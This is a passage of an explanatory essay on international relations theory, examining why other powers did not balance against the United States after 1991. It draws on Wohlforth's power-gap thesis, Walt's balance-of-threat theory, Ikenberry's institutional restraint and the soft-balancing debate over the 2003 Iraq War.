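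Trade also helped to pay for China's later military build-up. Morrison cites a 1997 World Bank forecast that China's share of world trade would rise from 3 per cent in 1992 to 9.8 per cent by 2020. It reached about 13 per cent. The official military budget grew more than tenfold between 2001 and 2024, before inflation, but the usual outside estimates put military spending at a steady 2 per cent or so of GDP. China could build a far stronger military without devoting a larger share of its economy to it because the economy itself grew, helped by domestic reform and high savings as well as exports.

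Schweller cites the historian Roy Douglas on a harsher version of the same sequence, in which the territory Stalin gained by cooperating with Hitler also made him better able to resist if Hitler later turned on him. China gained through trade rather than conquest, and it is unclear whether its leaders intended from the start to use the proceeds against the United States. Deng Xiaoping's advice in the early 1990s to keep a low profile and bide one's time would suit such a plan, but it would equally suit a poor country that wanted a few decades of peace to get rich.

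Whatever Beijing intended, growth made it easier for China to oppose Washington. American imports from China rose from about $100 billion in 2000 to about $427 billion in 2023, but fell from roughly 8 per cent of China's GDP to about 2.4 per cent. The later figure understates China's dependence somewhat, because Chinese parts also reach American buyers in goods assembled in Vietnam and Mexico.

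## The argument of 1999 that the power gap was too large to balance

Trade gave other governments a reason not to oppose the United States. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), the American political scientist William Wohlforth argued that they could not have opposed it effectively even if they had wanted to. He expected unipolarity to be durable and peaceful, contrary to the common view, and thought the main threat to it was that Americans might tire of their role abroad.

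### A lead in everything, and two oceans

Earlier leading states had been strong in some respects and weak in others. Brooks and Wohlforth, in *World Out of Balance* (2008), point out that when the British Empire was at its height, France and Russia both spent more on their armed forces than Britain did and had more men under arms. Around 1950 the United States had the largest economy and the best navy and air force, but the Soviet Union matched it in overall military strength and was better placed to seize territory in Europe and Asia. After 1991 no rival had such an advantage. To equal the United States, a country had to catch up in wealth, technology and military strength together.

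The lead was also cheap to maintain. Wohlforth's chapter in *America Unrivaled* reports that around 2000 the United States accounted for 55 per cent of military spending among the seven major powers and 80 per cent of their military research, while devoting only 3 to 4 per cent of its economy to defence, down from nearly 10 per cent between 1950 and 1970. If other countries had tried hard to catch up, the United States could have doubled its defence spending and still used a smaller share of its economy than in the early Cold War.

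Geography also discouraged balancing against the United States. Armies are hard to send across oceans, so most governments worry more about a strong neighbour than about a stronger state far away. The United States has an ocean on either side, while its potential rivals are close to one another. If Japan had doubled its forces in 1999 to gain more independence from Washington, Chinese and Korean generals would have felt the effect long before American generals did, and would have had reason to welcome American troops in the region. The old European coalitions, by contrast, faced neighbouring land powers.

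### Wohlforth's threshold

Wohlforth thinks that balancing is difficult even when a state is plainly trying to conquer its neighbours. He imagines a debate in London in May 1811 about why Europe had not balanced against Napoleon. Five coalitions had already failed, several states had changed sides, and Russia, the only other empire still able to resist, was working with France against Britain. The winning coalition formed only after Napoleon had invaded Russia and his defeats there and in Spain had shown that France was weaker than people thought.

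He gives three theoretical reasons for this pattern. Stopping a would-be conqueror benefits all states, including those that did not help, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Allies also quarrel over local matters, as Russia and Britain did over the Ottoman Empire. And an alliance strong enough to stop a very powerful state must be close, so its members give up some of the independence they are trying to protect.

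The argument implies that once power is concentrated enough, a counter-coalition is no longer worth forming. Until that threshold, a leading state that grows stronger alarms the others and makes them more likely to combine, but further growth worsens their prospects and makes them less likely to try. Wohlforth thinks the threshold is lower in a world of distant continents than it was in Europe, because neighbours distract each other more.

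A leader may not need half of all the strength in the system. Suppose, hypothetically, that it has 45 units and its three rivals have 20, 15 and 10. The rivals' combined strength equals the leader's, but they have separate commands and incompatible equipment, and each keeps some troops back to watch the other two. If they lose a quarter of their strength to poor coordination, they can use only about 34 units against the leader. In general, a leader with a share *s* of total strength outmatches a coalition of all the others that wastes a fraction *f* of its own strength if *s* > (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*), or *s* > (1 − *f*)/(2 − *f*). The leader needs more than 50 per cent if the coalition wastes nothing, but about 43 per cent is enough if it wastes a quarter.

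The formula assumes that a coalition is worth joining only if it can match the leader, but a weaker one might still be useful. Rivals with 34 units could perhaps keep a leader with 45 out of their own territory, especially if it had to cross an ocean to reach them, although they could do little to stop it elsewhere.

### Who goes first?

The three rivals would also have to start at the same time, and they have no way to ensure this. Suppose the one with 20 units begins to arm and looks for partners. The leader imposes sanctions that reduce this rival to 16 units. The neighbour with 15 is alarmed by the build-up and accepts the leader's protection. The leader's side now has 60 units, and the state that moved first has only 26 even if the smallest rival joins it. Each of the three would rather wait for the others to commit, so the coalition may never form even if all of them want it.

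Simms's *Introduction* (2011) to a journal symposium on Brooks and Wohlforth's book describes China as making this kind of calculation, not wanting to provoke American counter-measures before it was ready for them. If so, we should expect China to build up its forces quietly and avoid formal alliances. But this restraint, like Deng's advice to keep a low profile, would also make sense if China had no wish to challenge the United States.

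### Preventing a hegemon and overturning one

According to balance-of-power theory, states try to stop any one of them from becoming dominant. Brooks and Wohlforth accept this for the sake of argument, but deny that it predicts how states will respond to one that is already dominant. A coalition against a rising power can defend an existing balance, whereas a coalition against an established one has to create a balance while the dominant state uses its advantages to prevent it. Layne, as noted earlier, came to believe that his forecast failed partly because he had neglected this difference.

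The United States reached its position in an unusual way. For more than four decades the Soviet Union balanced against it, so other states did not have to. Then the Soviet Union collapsed, and within about two years the other powers faced an established leader whose rise they had never had a good opportunity to stop.

Brooks and Wohlforth set aside nuclear weapons, democracy and trade, and ask whether balancing would be likely if only the distribution of power had changed since the eighteenth century. They conclude that it would not. They also make the bolder claim that if China or Russia had had America's resources, it would probably have balanced against the United States even without fearing for its survival. This claim is central to their case because it attributes inaction to weakness rather than to satisfaction with American leadership. It is very hard to check, since a Russia with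 an economy the size of America's would have had different interests and probably a different government.

Europe came closest to having the necessary means. When Brooks and Wohlforth's book appeared in 2008, the European Union's 27 members together had a larger economy than the United States. But every member had to agree to any decision on defence, and a European superpower would have needed a government able to spend and fight on behalf of all of them. Creating one would have required countries such as France and Poland to give up far more independence than they had ever lost to American dominance.

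### How large was the gap?

By Brooks and Wohlforth's figures for 2006, the United States accounted for 66 per cent of military spending among the seven major powers, up from 47 per cent in 1991, but only 46 per cent of their output. In 2004 it spent about seven times as much on military research as Britain, France, Germany and Japan combined. Their table has no figure for military research in China or Russia, the two countries most likely to oppose the United States. The American lead was smaller in civilian technology. Japan, with well under half the population, had nearly as many triadic patents, which protect one invention in the United States, Europe and Japan.

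Simms remarks that the European Union, China and other powers could together have mustered enough economic strength to balance the United States "without difficulty". The output figures support his arithmetic, since the other six major powers had 54 per cent of the seven-country total. By the formula above, however, wasting only about 15 per cent of their output would have left them short of the United States. Four of the six were also American allies, and the other two, China and Russia, had less than 13 per cent of the total between them.

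The gap with China depends heavily on how we convert yuan into dollars. Market exchange rates measure what China's income would buy abroad. Purchasing power parity (PPP) adjusts for lower prices in China, where the same money buys more haircuts, housing and soldiers' labour. Before late 2007 the standard PPP estimate put China's economy in 2005 at about 71 per cent of America's. New price surveys then led the World Bank to cut the estimate to about 43 per cent. At market rates the figure was 18 per cent. Market rates are better for judging what China can import, such as Russian jet engines, and PPP is better for pay and food. For a warship built in Shanghai with some foreign components, the right figure is somewhere between the two.

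Brooks and Wohlforth use market rates for China in 2006. But their chart of power since the eighteenth century uses a PPP-style estimate for China in 1985, as they acknowledge in a note, so the chart understates how fast China grew between those dates.

The table updates the comparison. The 2006 figures come from Brooks and Wohlforth, and the 2005 PPP figure comes from the World Bank. The later figures use data from the World Bank for output, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute for military spending, and the OECD for research.

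| China as a percentage of the United States | 2006 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Output, market rates | 20 | about 65 (2024) |
| Output, PPP | 43 (2005) | about 130 (2024) |
| Military spending, market rates | 9 | about 31 (2024) |
| All research and development, PPP | 34 | about 95 (2023) |

The research figure for 2006 is probably too high because it relies on price estimates from before the World Bank's correction, so China has probably gained even more ground than the table suggests. Its gains have come largely from the shares of countries other than the United States. At market rates, the United States produced 27.5 per cent of world output in 2006 and about 26 per cent in 2024, while Japan's share fell from 9 per cent to less than 4. The American share of the seven powers' military spending fell to about 57 per cent, still well above its level in 1991. The American lead over China has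 therefore narrowed a great deal, though it has widened over most of the other powers.

### Fiammenghi's security curve

Fiammenghi, in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011), tried to fit Waltz's and Wohlforth's claims into one theory. He plots a state's security, meaning its chance of survival, against its share of the power in the system. At first security rises with power, because a stronger state deters enemies and attracts allies. Then it falls, because the state's allies start to fear its control more than they fear their common enemies, and neutral states join the other side. At very high levels of power, security rises again because resistance has become hopeless and other states comply. Waltz's theory describes the falling middle part of the curve, and Wohlforth's describes the final rise.

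Fiammenghi puts the first turning point at about a third of the system's military resources. He takes this from a study by Jack Levy and William Thompson, who found that European land powers tended to provoke coalitions once they reached that share. The second would be 50 per cent if alliances worked perfectly. Since they do not, he lowers it to about 45 per cent, a figure Thompson had used to define a nearly unipolar system. Under the formula above, 45 per cent implies that a coalition wastes about 18 per cent of its strength, which seems modest for an alliance of several great powers.

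The curve also explains why Germany was safer under Bismarck in 1887, when it had a web of treaties, than in 1908, when it was much stronger. It is less helpful for the United States, whose survival was hardly in question after 1991. American strategists wanted to know whether other states would obstruct them, and even a country entirely safe from conquest can face a good deal of obstruction.

Fiammenghi admits that his one-third figure may seem arbitrary and that the threshold may need to be worked out separately for each historical system. The choice of which states to count matters just as much. In 2024 the United States accounted for 57 per cent of the seven major powers' military spending, well past his second turning point, but only 37 per cent of the world's, in the dangerous middle of the curve. Its share of the combined spending of the United States, China and Russia was nearly 70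 per cent.

### China's longer road

By 2016 China was clearly stronger than Russia, Japan or Germany, but Brooks and Wohlforth did not regard it as America's equal. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-first Century*, they argued that China would need longer to catch up than earlier rising powers had, because it was much further behind the leading state in technology and had a larger military gap to close. China would also have more trouble turning wealth into military power, since modern weapons depend on skills and systems that take decades to build.

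The last point matters most for balancing. In 1933 Germany had an army of 100,000 men and almost no air force, and seven years later it conquered France. China bought the unfinished hull of a Soviet aircraft carrier from Ukraine in 1998 and did not commission the ship until 2012. Brooks and Wohlforth make a similar point about the Soviet Union, which could keep up in the mid-twentieth century by putting more steel and labour into its industry but could not by the 1980s. If they are right, a government that decides to balance may see no results for twenty years and must endure the leader's countermeasures in the meantime.

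Brooks and Wohlforth described the stages that a great power has to pass through to become a superpower, rather than giving a date. This improved on asking whether the world was unipolar or multipolar, since China could rise a long way without changing the answer. It also makes their argument easier to check. Of the three obstacles they identified, the technological one has shrunk the most, judging by research spending, which is only a rough guide to what a country can build. In 2023, in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, they still placed the United States "safely above China".

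A country may not need to match the strongest state to count as a pole. An analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that scholars have counted Austria-Hungary and imperial Japan as poles, although both were far weaker than the strongest state of their time. By that standard, China could become a pole long before its navy was as large as America's.

### Unable, or unwilling?

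Wohlforth's argument is partly circular. He defines a unipolar system as one in which a single state has passed the threshold beyond which balancing is prohibitively costly. If a coalition did succeed in balancing the United States, he could reply that the system had not been unipolar. The claim that states do not balance in a unipolar system is then true by definition, and his argument depends on whether the United States had passed the threshold in 1991. We cannot use the absence of balancing to show that it had, because the threshold is supposed to explain that absence.

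Comparisons with earlier leading states provide some independent evidence, since none of them was as far ahead in as many respects as the United States. In 2008 Brooks and Wohlforth also made a prediction with a time limit, which Waltz did not do in 2000. They saw no reason to expect outside constraints to impede American efforts to revise the international system over the next two decades. An effective balancing coalition before 2028 would count heavily against this prediction.

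Even if the gap made balancing hopeless, other states did not necessarily accept American dominance. Fiammenghi himself says that China, Russia and Iran may dislike it but lack the means to challenge it. Erik Voeten, in the same symposium as Simms, adds that states with no hope of changing the balance of power also have less reason to side with Washington. During the Cold War, an ally had to consider whether a quarrel with the United States would help the Soviet Union. Afterwards, it could pursue its own short-term interests. Asian governments that resented their dependence on the International Monetary Fund after the financial crisis of 1997–98 set up the Chiang Mai Initiative, which gave them another source of emergency loans but did not weaken the United States militarily.

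We also cannot tell from a gap in resources whether the leading state will use its advantage. Kupchan, writing in the same collection as Wohlforth, expected unipolarity to end within a decade or two, partly because Americans were losing interest in running the world. A month into the Kosovo war, before any American had died in it, the House of Representatives split 213 to 213 on a resolution endorsing the bombing. Balancing becomes less dangerous if other states doubt that Washington will bother to punish the first state to try it. But they also have less reason to balance against a United States that has lost interest in their affairs.

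The argument is weakest at explaining why some states did less than they could have. The size of the gap can explain why no coalition formed, but not why Germany cut its forces in the 1990s. Waltz's explanation, the shortage of great powers, has the same limit. Explaining the cuts requires knowing what Germany thought the United States intended to do with its power.

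## The argument that the United States did not look threatening

Stephen Walt, an American political scientist, explains choices like Germany's by what governments feared. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), the study of the Middle East that Schweller criticised, he examined 36 alliances formed between 1955 and 1979. He concluded that states balance against whichever state threatens them most, which may not be the strongest, and this became known as balance-of-threat theory. On this theory, a government that did not expect the United States to harm it had no reason to pay for protection, even if it could afford it.

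### The four parts of a threat

Walt judges a threat by a state's total power, its proximity, its capacity to attack, and how aggressive other states believe it to be. An increase in any of the four makes balancing more likely if the others stay the same. But Walt (2002), in *Keeping the World Off-Balance*, concedes that nobody has found a valid way to add them together. The theory therefore can't predict whether a government will worry more about a powerful overseas state that seems unaggressive or a weaker neighbour that seems aggressive.

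The best evidence for this argument comes from before unipolarity. In the late 1940s the United States had almost half of the world's output and, until 1949, the only atomic bombs. Western Europe still sided with it against the weaker Soviet Union, because the Soviet army was much closer, was built to attack, and had just helped Stalin impose communist governments on Eastern Europe. If power alone drove alliances, Western Europe should have sided with the Soviet Union.

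After 1991 the four parts had different effects on whether other states were likely to balance. American power worried other states, but Walt accepts Wohlforth's point that a large enough lead also makes opposition look futile, so he thinks the net effect is uncertain. The American capacity to attack clearly made balancing more likely. The air campaigns against Iraq in 1991, Yugoslavia in 1999 and Afghanistan in 2001 showed that the United States could destroy armed forces almost anywhere. Its plans for missile defence alarmed China, whose chief arms-control official, Sha Zukang, asked in 2000: "How can we base our own national security on your assurances of good will?" That leaves distance and perceived intentions to explain why other major powers felt safe.

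In *Preserving the Unipolar Moment* (1997), Michael Mastanduno inferred from the theory that a dominant state can prolong its position by reassuring other states. He found that American security policy in the 1990s fit this strategy, while economic policy treated Japan and the Europeans as competitors, as balance-of-power theory would predict. In a passage that Ikenberry quotes, Mastanduno wrote that many governments in Europe and Asia worried less about American strength than about the United States drifting away.

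Bringing American troops home might not have made other states feel safer. Walt thought soldiers in Germany or South Korea protected their hosts without posing much danger to anyone else. A force of long-range bombers and missiles based in the United States would protect allies less and still frighten rivals.

### No conquest, and a long way off

The phrase "benign intentions" covers several claims, which apply to different countries. One is that the United States did not want to conquer any major power. Walt calls it self-righteous and sometimes trigger-happy, but not hungry for territory. This was enough to reassure Britain, France, Germany and Japan. It was less reassuring to China, which feared losing Taiwan for good rather than being invaded. Walt cites a Russian commentator who worried that working missile defences would free Washington to intervene in places such as Georgia, or wherever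 it saw a genocide. In a note, Walt allows that China and Russia may be partial exceptions to his argument.

The claim does not hold for Iraq, which the United States invaded in 2003, or for Iran, which George W. Bush had grouped with Iraq and North Korea as an "axis of evil" the year before. A government that expects the Americans to overthrow it is little reassured that they won't annex the country. But such governments were weak. Walt counted Cuba, Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya and North Korea as America's main recent enemies, and in 1999 they spent $10.6 billion on defence between them, less than 4 per cent of the American defence budget. Because they were so weak, we can't infer from the absence of a coalition among them whether they trusted Washington.

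Wohlforth also stressed distance, which is a separate claim because it would have made even an aggressive United States look less dangerous. The major powers of Europe and Asia had old territorial disputes with one another and none with Washington. But bases abroad put American forces much closer to some states. Tens of thousands of American troops were stationed near China, in Japan and South Korea, and by the summer of 2003 American armies were on either side of Iran, in Iraq and Afghanistan. Distance also doesn't explain why Canada and Mexico, which border the United States, did not balance against it. Walt attributes this mainly to their weakness.

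### Restraint through institutions

Ikenberry argues that American allies did not fear domination because the United States had limited its own power through institutions it shared with them. In 1945, he says, it could instead have dominated its weaker partners or abandoned them. It chose institutions because favourable rules might outlast its lead, and because constant coercion takes a lot of resources. The weaker states accepted because they received help when they most needed it, along with some protection against domination and abandonment.

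He compares the result to a constitution. A party that loses an election can accept defeat because the winner is not allowed to use the government to destroy it. In his view, alliances and trade rules similarly reduce "the returns to power", so a state that wins one dispute cannot use the victory to win all the later ones. The openness of American politics also helps, because foreign governments can see policy being made and lobby the people who make it.

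One of his examples of the limits on American power is the trade dispute with Japan. Between 1993 and 1995 the Clinton administration pressed Japan to accept numerical targets for its imports and threatened sanctions over cars. Japan largely refused, even though its economic slump and its dependence on American troops for defence should have made it easy to pressure. From 1995 it could also challenge such sanctions at the World Trade Organization.

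This restraint applied to Japan and most of Western Europe. A 1997 agreement gave Russia a forum for consultation with NATO, but no veto over the alliance's enlargement or its war over Kosovo. China could block resolutions in the Security Council but had no say in American alliances in Asia. The United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq and, starting in 2006, on Iran.

Walt doubts that the institutions constrained Washington very tightly, even in its dealings with friends. In 2001 the European allies invoked NATO's mutual-defence clause on America's behalf, but the United States chose not to fight in Afghanistan through NATO because it wanted to consult fewer governments.

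### Trust between liberal governments

John Owen, in a chapter of Ikenberry's collection, argues that whether the United States looked benign depended on the observer's ideology. Liberal elites in Europe and Japan wanted roughly the same kind of society as Americans, so they had little reason to fear that American power would thwart them. Communists, ultranationalists and theocrats concluded, correctly in Owen's view, that the United States would like them replaced. The United States then treated liberal states better, which confirmed both groups' opinions.

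His most persuasive evidence comes from disagreements within single countries. After Mussolini fell in 1943, Italian communists feared American power and welcomed Soviet power, while liberals and Christian Democrats did the reverse. They all lived in the same country and faced the same distribution of power, so neither distance nor power can explain why they disagreed.

Owen's theory tries to explain China and Iran, which the claims about conquest, distance and institutions treat as exceptions. He thinks China was balancing against the United States from the early 1990s because its rulers were antiliberal, and that Russia wavered because its elite was divided. He cites military spending between 1995 and 1999, which after inflation fell slightly in Britain, France and Germany but rose by 47 per cent in China. But China's economy grew by about 40 per cent in those years, which is enough to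 account for most of the increase.

The theory also has trouble explaining why some illiberal states were friendly to the United States. Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, relied on American protection, and communist Vietnam was improving its relations with Washington. Owen answers that governments set ideology aside when a foreign danger is more pressing than a domestic one, as in the wartime alliance with Stalin. That is sensible, but he offers no way to weigh the two dangers against each other, and Walt's theory has a similar problem.

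### Can restraint prove anything about the future?

Waltz and Layne objected that intentions can change while the power remains. In October 2000 Bush, then a candidate, said the United States should be a humble nation, and less than two and a half years later he invaded Iraq. Walt did not think good behaviour removed the problem either. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why others may fear America's power*, a review of his book *Taming American Power* (2005), quotes him as saying that states are generally uncomfortable with a much stronger one, "no matter how virtuous or benevolent". Walt thought restraint was worth practising because it reduces this discomfort.

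The reply to Waltz and Layne is that other states can learn more from some conduct than from promises. Walt dismisses statements of goodwill as "cheap talk" and wants Washington to make concessions that give up something it values. Suppose an ally thinks the American government is equally likely to be restrained or domineering. A restrained government would obey an unwelcome trade ruling 90 per cent of the time, and a domineering one 30 per cent. If the United States obeys, the ally should raise its estimate that the government is restrained from 50 to 75 per cent, and after three such rulings, if they are independent, to about 96 per cent. But if the ruling is so trivial that even a domineering government would obey it 85 per cent of the time, a single case raises the estimate only to 51 per cent. Walt praises the Clinton administration for accepting a German as head of the International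 Monetary Fund in 2000, but that concession seems closer to the trivial kind.

These rulings are evidence about the present government only. If each presidential term brings a 20 per cent risk that a restrained government gives way to a domineering one for good, the ally's 96 per cent falls to 49 after three terms. If institutions halve that risk, it falls only to 70. So Waltz and Layne are right that no signal can establish what the United States will do later, and Ikenberry is right that institutions could make a large difference to a government deciding whether to arm. It is harder to say how much institutions reduce the risk. Ikenberry thinks they become harder to leave as more people come to depend on them, as with a widely used computer operating system. That is plausible for trade rules, but it was not true of the treaty limiting missile defences, which the United States left in June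 2002 after giving Russia the required six months' notice.

### Polls and votes up to 2008

The invasion of Iraq showed how quickly opinion of the United States could change. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in many countries whether they had a favourable view of the United States.

| Favourable view of the United States (per cent) | Summer 2002 | March 2003 | May 2003 | Spring 2008 |
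|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 75 | 48 | 70 | 53 |
| France | 62 | 31 | 42 | 42 |
| Germany | 60 | 25 | 45 | 31 |
| Russia | 61 | 28 | 37 | 46 |
| Turkey | 30 | 12 | 15 | 12 |

Pew interviewed more than 38,000 people in 44 countries in 2002. In March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, it interviewed only about 500 people in most of the countries it covered, so any one figure could be off by four or five points. The falls in favorable views of the United States between the two surveys were far larger than that.

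People can view a country unfavourably without fearing it, but in May 2003 Pew also asked whether people worried that the United States could become a military threat to their own country. In both Russia and Turkey, an American ally since 1952, 71 per cent were at least somewhat worried. Even in Kuwait, which American troops had liberated in 1991, 53 per cent were worried.

Even so, polls are weak evidence of what governments intend to do with their armies. Respondents face no consequences for their answers, and they may be judging a president or a single war. Ikenberry (2003), in *Strategic Reactions to American Preeminence*, a paper for the US National Intelligence Council, called the turn in world opinion perhaps the most important unknown, because politicians could now win votes by opposing Washington. One of his examples was Roh Moo-hyun, who was elected president of South Korea in December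 2002 after a campaign that drew on anti-American feeling. But in 2004 Roh sent about 3,000 troops to Iraq to help the Americans.

Votes in the United Nations General Assembly record what governments do, but governments risk very little by casting them. In an analysis on Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public, Voeten found that agreement with the United States had declined since the early 1960s, apart from a rise in the early and mid-1990s. The main exception was the formerly communist countries of Eastern Europe and Central Asia, which moved closer to Washington. Countries outside Europe came to vote with the United States less often than the United States had voted with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. By the State Department's count, which leaves out abstentions, other members agreed with the United States in 50.6 per cent of contested votes in 1995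 and 18.3 per cent in 2007.

Other states' agreement with the United States in UN General Assembly votes began to decline three decades before unipolarity, so unipolarity cannot be the main cause. Voeten attributes part of the decline to peculiarities of the Assembly, where the same resolutions come up year after year. In October 2007 the Assembly condemned the American embargo on Cuba by 184 votes to 4. Every other NATO member voted against the United States, but none was preparing to use force over the embargo.

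### Fear without realignment

Balance-of-threat theory would be weakened if other states became much more afraid of the United States without changing their alignments. The years after 2003 come close to such a case. Walt (2005, *In the National Interest*) wrote that America's standing had plummeted and that many traditional allies were looking for ways to constrain the United States. Several governments opposed the Iraq War diplomatically and refused to help. Yet Turkey stayed in NATO, seven more formerly communist countries joined in 2004, and France, which had led the opposition to the war, returned to the alliance's military command in 2009.

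Walt's theory could still be right if the leaders who decided on alliances were less afraid than the people Pew surveyed. French and German leaders thought the invasion was a dangerous mistake, but there is no sign that they expected the United States to attack France or Germany. Turkey is harder to reconcile with the theory because so many Turks said they were worried, although its generals had worked with the Americans for half a century and may have judged the risk differently. We would need evidence such as war plans and intelligence assessments to know what leaders feared. Treating the absence of a coalition as evidence that they felt safe would make the theory impossible to disprove.

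The invasion also helps to test Walt's explanation against Wohlforth's, because it changed American conduct much more than it changed the power gap. Wohlforth would expect no coalition either way, while Walt would expect more opposition as the threat grew. Ikenberry predicted in 2003 that a coalition was unlikely even if Washington kept antagonising other states as it had over Iraq. If he was right, other states' views of American intentions affected how much they helped the United States, but did less to prevent a coalition than Ikenberry's own account of restraint suggests. Walt can answer that Iraq was not a major power, so the war hardly raised the danger to the states capable of forming a coalition. He cannot give the same answer about the threats Washington has made against its own allies since 2025.

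## The 2003 Iraq War and the dispute over soft balancing

In early 2003 France, Germany, Russia, China and Turkey each refused the United States something it wanted for its invasion of Iraq. Some scholars saw this as soft balancing and expected stronger opposition to follow. Others saw a quarrel over one war, and thought several leaders had electoral reasons to prolong the quarrel.

### What the opponents did

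In September 2002 George W. Bush asked the United Nations to act against Iraq, which he accused of hiding chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. In November the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441, which sent inspectors back to Iraq and warned of "serious consequences" if it did not disarm. France bargained hard to keep out wording that would have let the United States and Britain go to war without returning to the Council. Washington still claimed that the resolution authorised an attack.

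In January 2003 the United States asked NATO to help defend Turkey, which borders Iraq, if war broke out. That month and the next, France, Germany and Belgium blocked plans to send surveillance aircraft and anti-missile batteries, because they thought approving the plans would mean accepting war as inevitable. NATO bypassed France by moving the decision to a committee where France had no seat because it was then outside the military command.

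On 24 February the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution declaring that Iraq had missed its final opportunity. Paul recounts that on 5 March the French, German and Russian foreign ministers promised to block any resolution authorising force, and that China took the same position the next day. The sponsors could not find the nine votes they needed and withdrew the draft. The invasion began on 20 March.

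Turkey's refusal mattered more to the generals. The United States wanted to send up to 62,000 troops through Turkey to open a northern front, and offered about $6 billion in grants, plus loans. On 1 March the Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 in favour, with 19 abstentions, but the motion failed by three votes because the rules required a majority of the 533 members present. Brooks and Wohlforth note that some members may not have known this rule.

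Saudi Arabia did not allow a ground invasion from its territory either. But Germany let American forces use their bases there, and German soldiers guarded the bases so that American troops could leave for Iraq. France and Germany kept their airspace open to American military aircraft. They could have done much more to hinder the invasion.

### The cost to Washington

Ships carrying an American division's equipment waited off the Turkish coast and then had to sail to Kuwait. The division missed the start of the war, but Baghdad fell within three weeks. Brooks and Wohlforth conclude that the loss of the northern route did not make the invasion less effective, although nobody could be sure of this beforehand.

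The lack of UN approval hurt Washington more after the invasion than before it. Paul points out that many governments would not send peacekeepers without it. India gave this reason in July 2003 when it declined an American request for about 17,000 troops. Foreign governments also contributed far less money than in 1991, when allies paid about $54 billion of the $61 billion cost of driving Iraq out of Kuwait. But the diplomatic opposition probably explains only part of the difference. In 1991 Iraq had conquered a neighbour and threatened Saudi Arabia, so other governments had better reasons to pay.

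The opposition in the Security Council soon weakened. Two days after the war began, the French president, Jacques Chirac, vowed to block any resolution that let the Americans and British administer Iraq. But in May, France, Germany, Russia and China voted for resolution 1483, which recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers and gave them control of Iraq's oil revenue.

Paul calls Resolution 1546 of June 2004 a partial victory for the war's opponents. It provided for the occupation to end by 30 June and for elections by January 2005, but left the United States in charge of security. Washington had already agreed with Iraqi politicians in November 2003 to hand over power by the end of June. The insurgency and demands for elections from Iraq's leading Shia cleric probably did more to bring about the handover than French diplomacy did.

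### From votes to alliances

Pape thought that the Bush administration's claim to a right to wage preventive war would change how other major powers saw the United States. Even powers that did not expect an American attack could fear that American wars would cause terrorism and disorder near them, or that the United States would become strong enough to dictate to everyone. His argument therefore depends on perceived intentions, as balance-of-threat theory does.

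Pape did not expect soft measures to stop the American army. They mattered partly because they could help governments solve the problem of who goes first, since voting against the unipole with others is much less risky than being the first to arm against it. Governments that keep cooperating this way learn which partners stand firm under pressure and come to expect one another's support. Pape warned that they could then move on to hard balancing if Washington kept fighting aggressive wars without international support.

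Suppose a military coalition fails if any one of three partners backs out. If each is 80 per cent likely to stand firm, and their decisions are independent, all three will stand firm about 51 per cent of the time. If years of cooperation raise each partner's likelihood to 95 per cent, that figure rises to about 86 per cent. A small improvement in trust could therefore make a coalition much more attractive. But votes in the Security Council are a poor way to build that trust, because even an unreliable partner will vote with the others when doing so carries little risk.

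In Paul's version, soft balancing need not lead to hard balancing. He expects soft balancing when a dominant state's military conduct worries other major powers but does not endanger their survival, when they need its markets and protection, and when their resistance is too indirect for it to punish easily. They then use institutions and limited diplomatic coalitions to deny its wars legitimacy, hoping it will return to acting through institutions in which they have a say.

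His other case is Kosovo. On 26 March 1999 Russia and China asked the Security Council to demand an immediate halt to NATO's bombing and lost by twelve votes to three. Russia also suspended cooperation with NATO, but then helped persuade the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, to accept NATO's terms. It later secured a place for about 3,600 Russian troops in the peacekeeping force. Paul concludes that soft balancing can influence the settlement even when it does not prevent the war. But Russia's influence came largely from helping NATO end the war, which is hard to describe as balancing against it.

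Paul suggests that soft balancing has partly succeeded if the stronger state responds by behaving less aggressively. It would be hard to show that soft balancing over Iraq had this effect. He thought the United States had become less likely to overthrow Iran's government, but he attributed this to the poor results of the occupation and the growing insurgency. American leaders could have drawn the same lesson even if France had supported the war.

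### Four other reasons to oppose Washington

Brooks and Wohlforth accept that other states sometimes obstructed the United States, but argue that fear of American power did not cause it. They offer four other explanations: economic interest, regional security, disagreement over a policy, and domestic politics. They test these against the four cases that advocates of soft balancing cited most often.

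Commercial need explains Russia's arms sales to its partners China and India, as discussed earlier. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which Russia, China and four Central Asian states founded in 2001, grew out of talks on the old Soviet-Chinese border, and its members' main shared worry was Islamist militancy. It looks more like an attempt to counter American power than the arms sales do, because it excluded the United States, but it quickly condemned the attacks of 11 September and later supported the campaign against terrorism.

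Events soon after Brooks and Wohlforth's article fit their account less well. In July 2005 the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation asked the American-led coalition to set a date for leaving its bases in Central Asia, and within months Uzbekistan had made American forces leave. Pape lists denying bases as a method of soft balancing. But Uzbekistan had a more immediate reason, because Washington had criticised its government for shooting protesters in Andijan that May. Kyrgyzstan signed the same appeal but let the United States keep its base there until 2014, at a much higher rent.

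Russia's help to Iran's nuclear programme also had an obvious commercial motive. The reactor it was building at Bushehr was worth up to $1 billion, and supporters of the relationship claimed it could eventually bring in more than $8 billion and involve over 300 Russian companies. There was little demand left for new reactors at home. Russia also wanted Iran's cooperation on oil and gas in the Caspian Sea. When inspectors discovered in 2002 and 2003 how much nuclear work Iran had hidden, Russia pressed Iran to accept stricter inspections and to return its used fuel to Russia. Vladimir Putin feared Western companies would take Russia's place if it withdrew altogether. Between 2006 and 2010 Russia voted for four rounds of UN sanctions on Iran, which a government using Iran to weaken the United States would have had good reason to veto.

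European defence plans offer the clearest test because balancing and the rival explanation imply opposite responses to American withdrawal. If the Europeans were building forces to protect themselves from American power, they should have done less when the United States became weaker or less involved in Europe. Nicole Gnesotto, who directed the European Union's security institute, said instead that Europeans had to organise themselves because they could no longer count on American help in crises that were not vital to the United States. If she was right, American withdrawal would make them do more. The EU expected to have seven battle groups of 1,500 soldiers each in 2007, for small interventions. Money spent on these troops could not go to the advanced weapons that might have narrowed the gap with the United States.

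### Iraq on both readings

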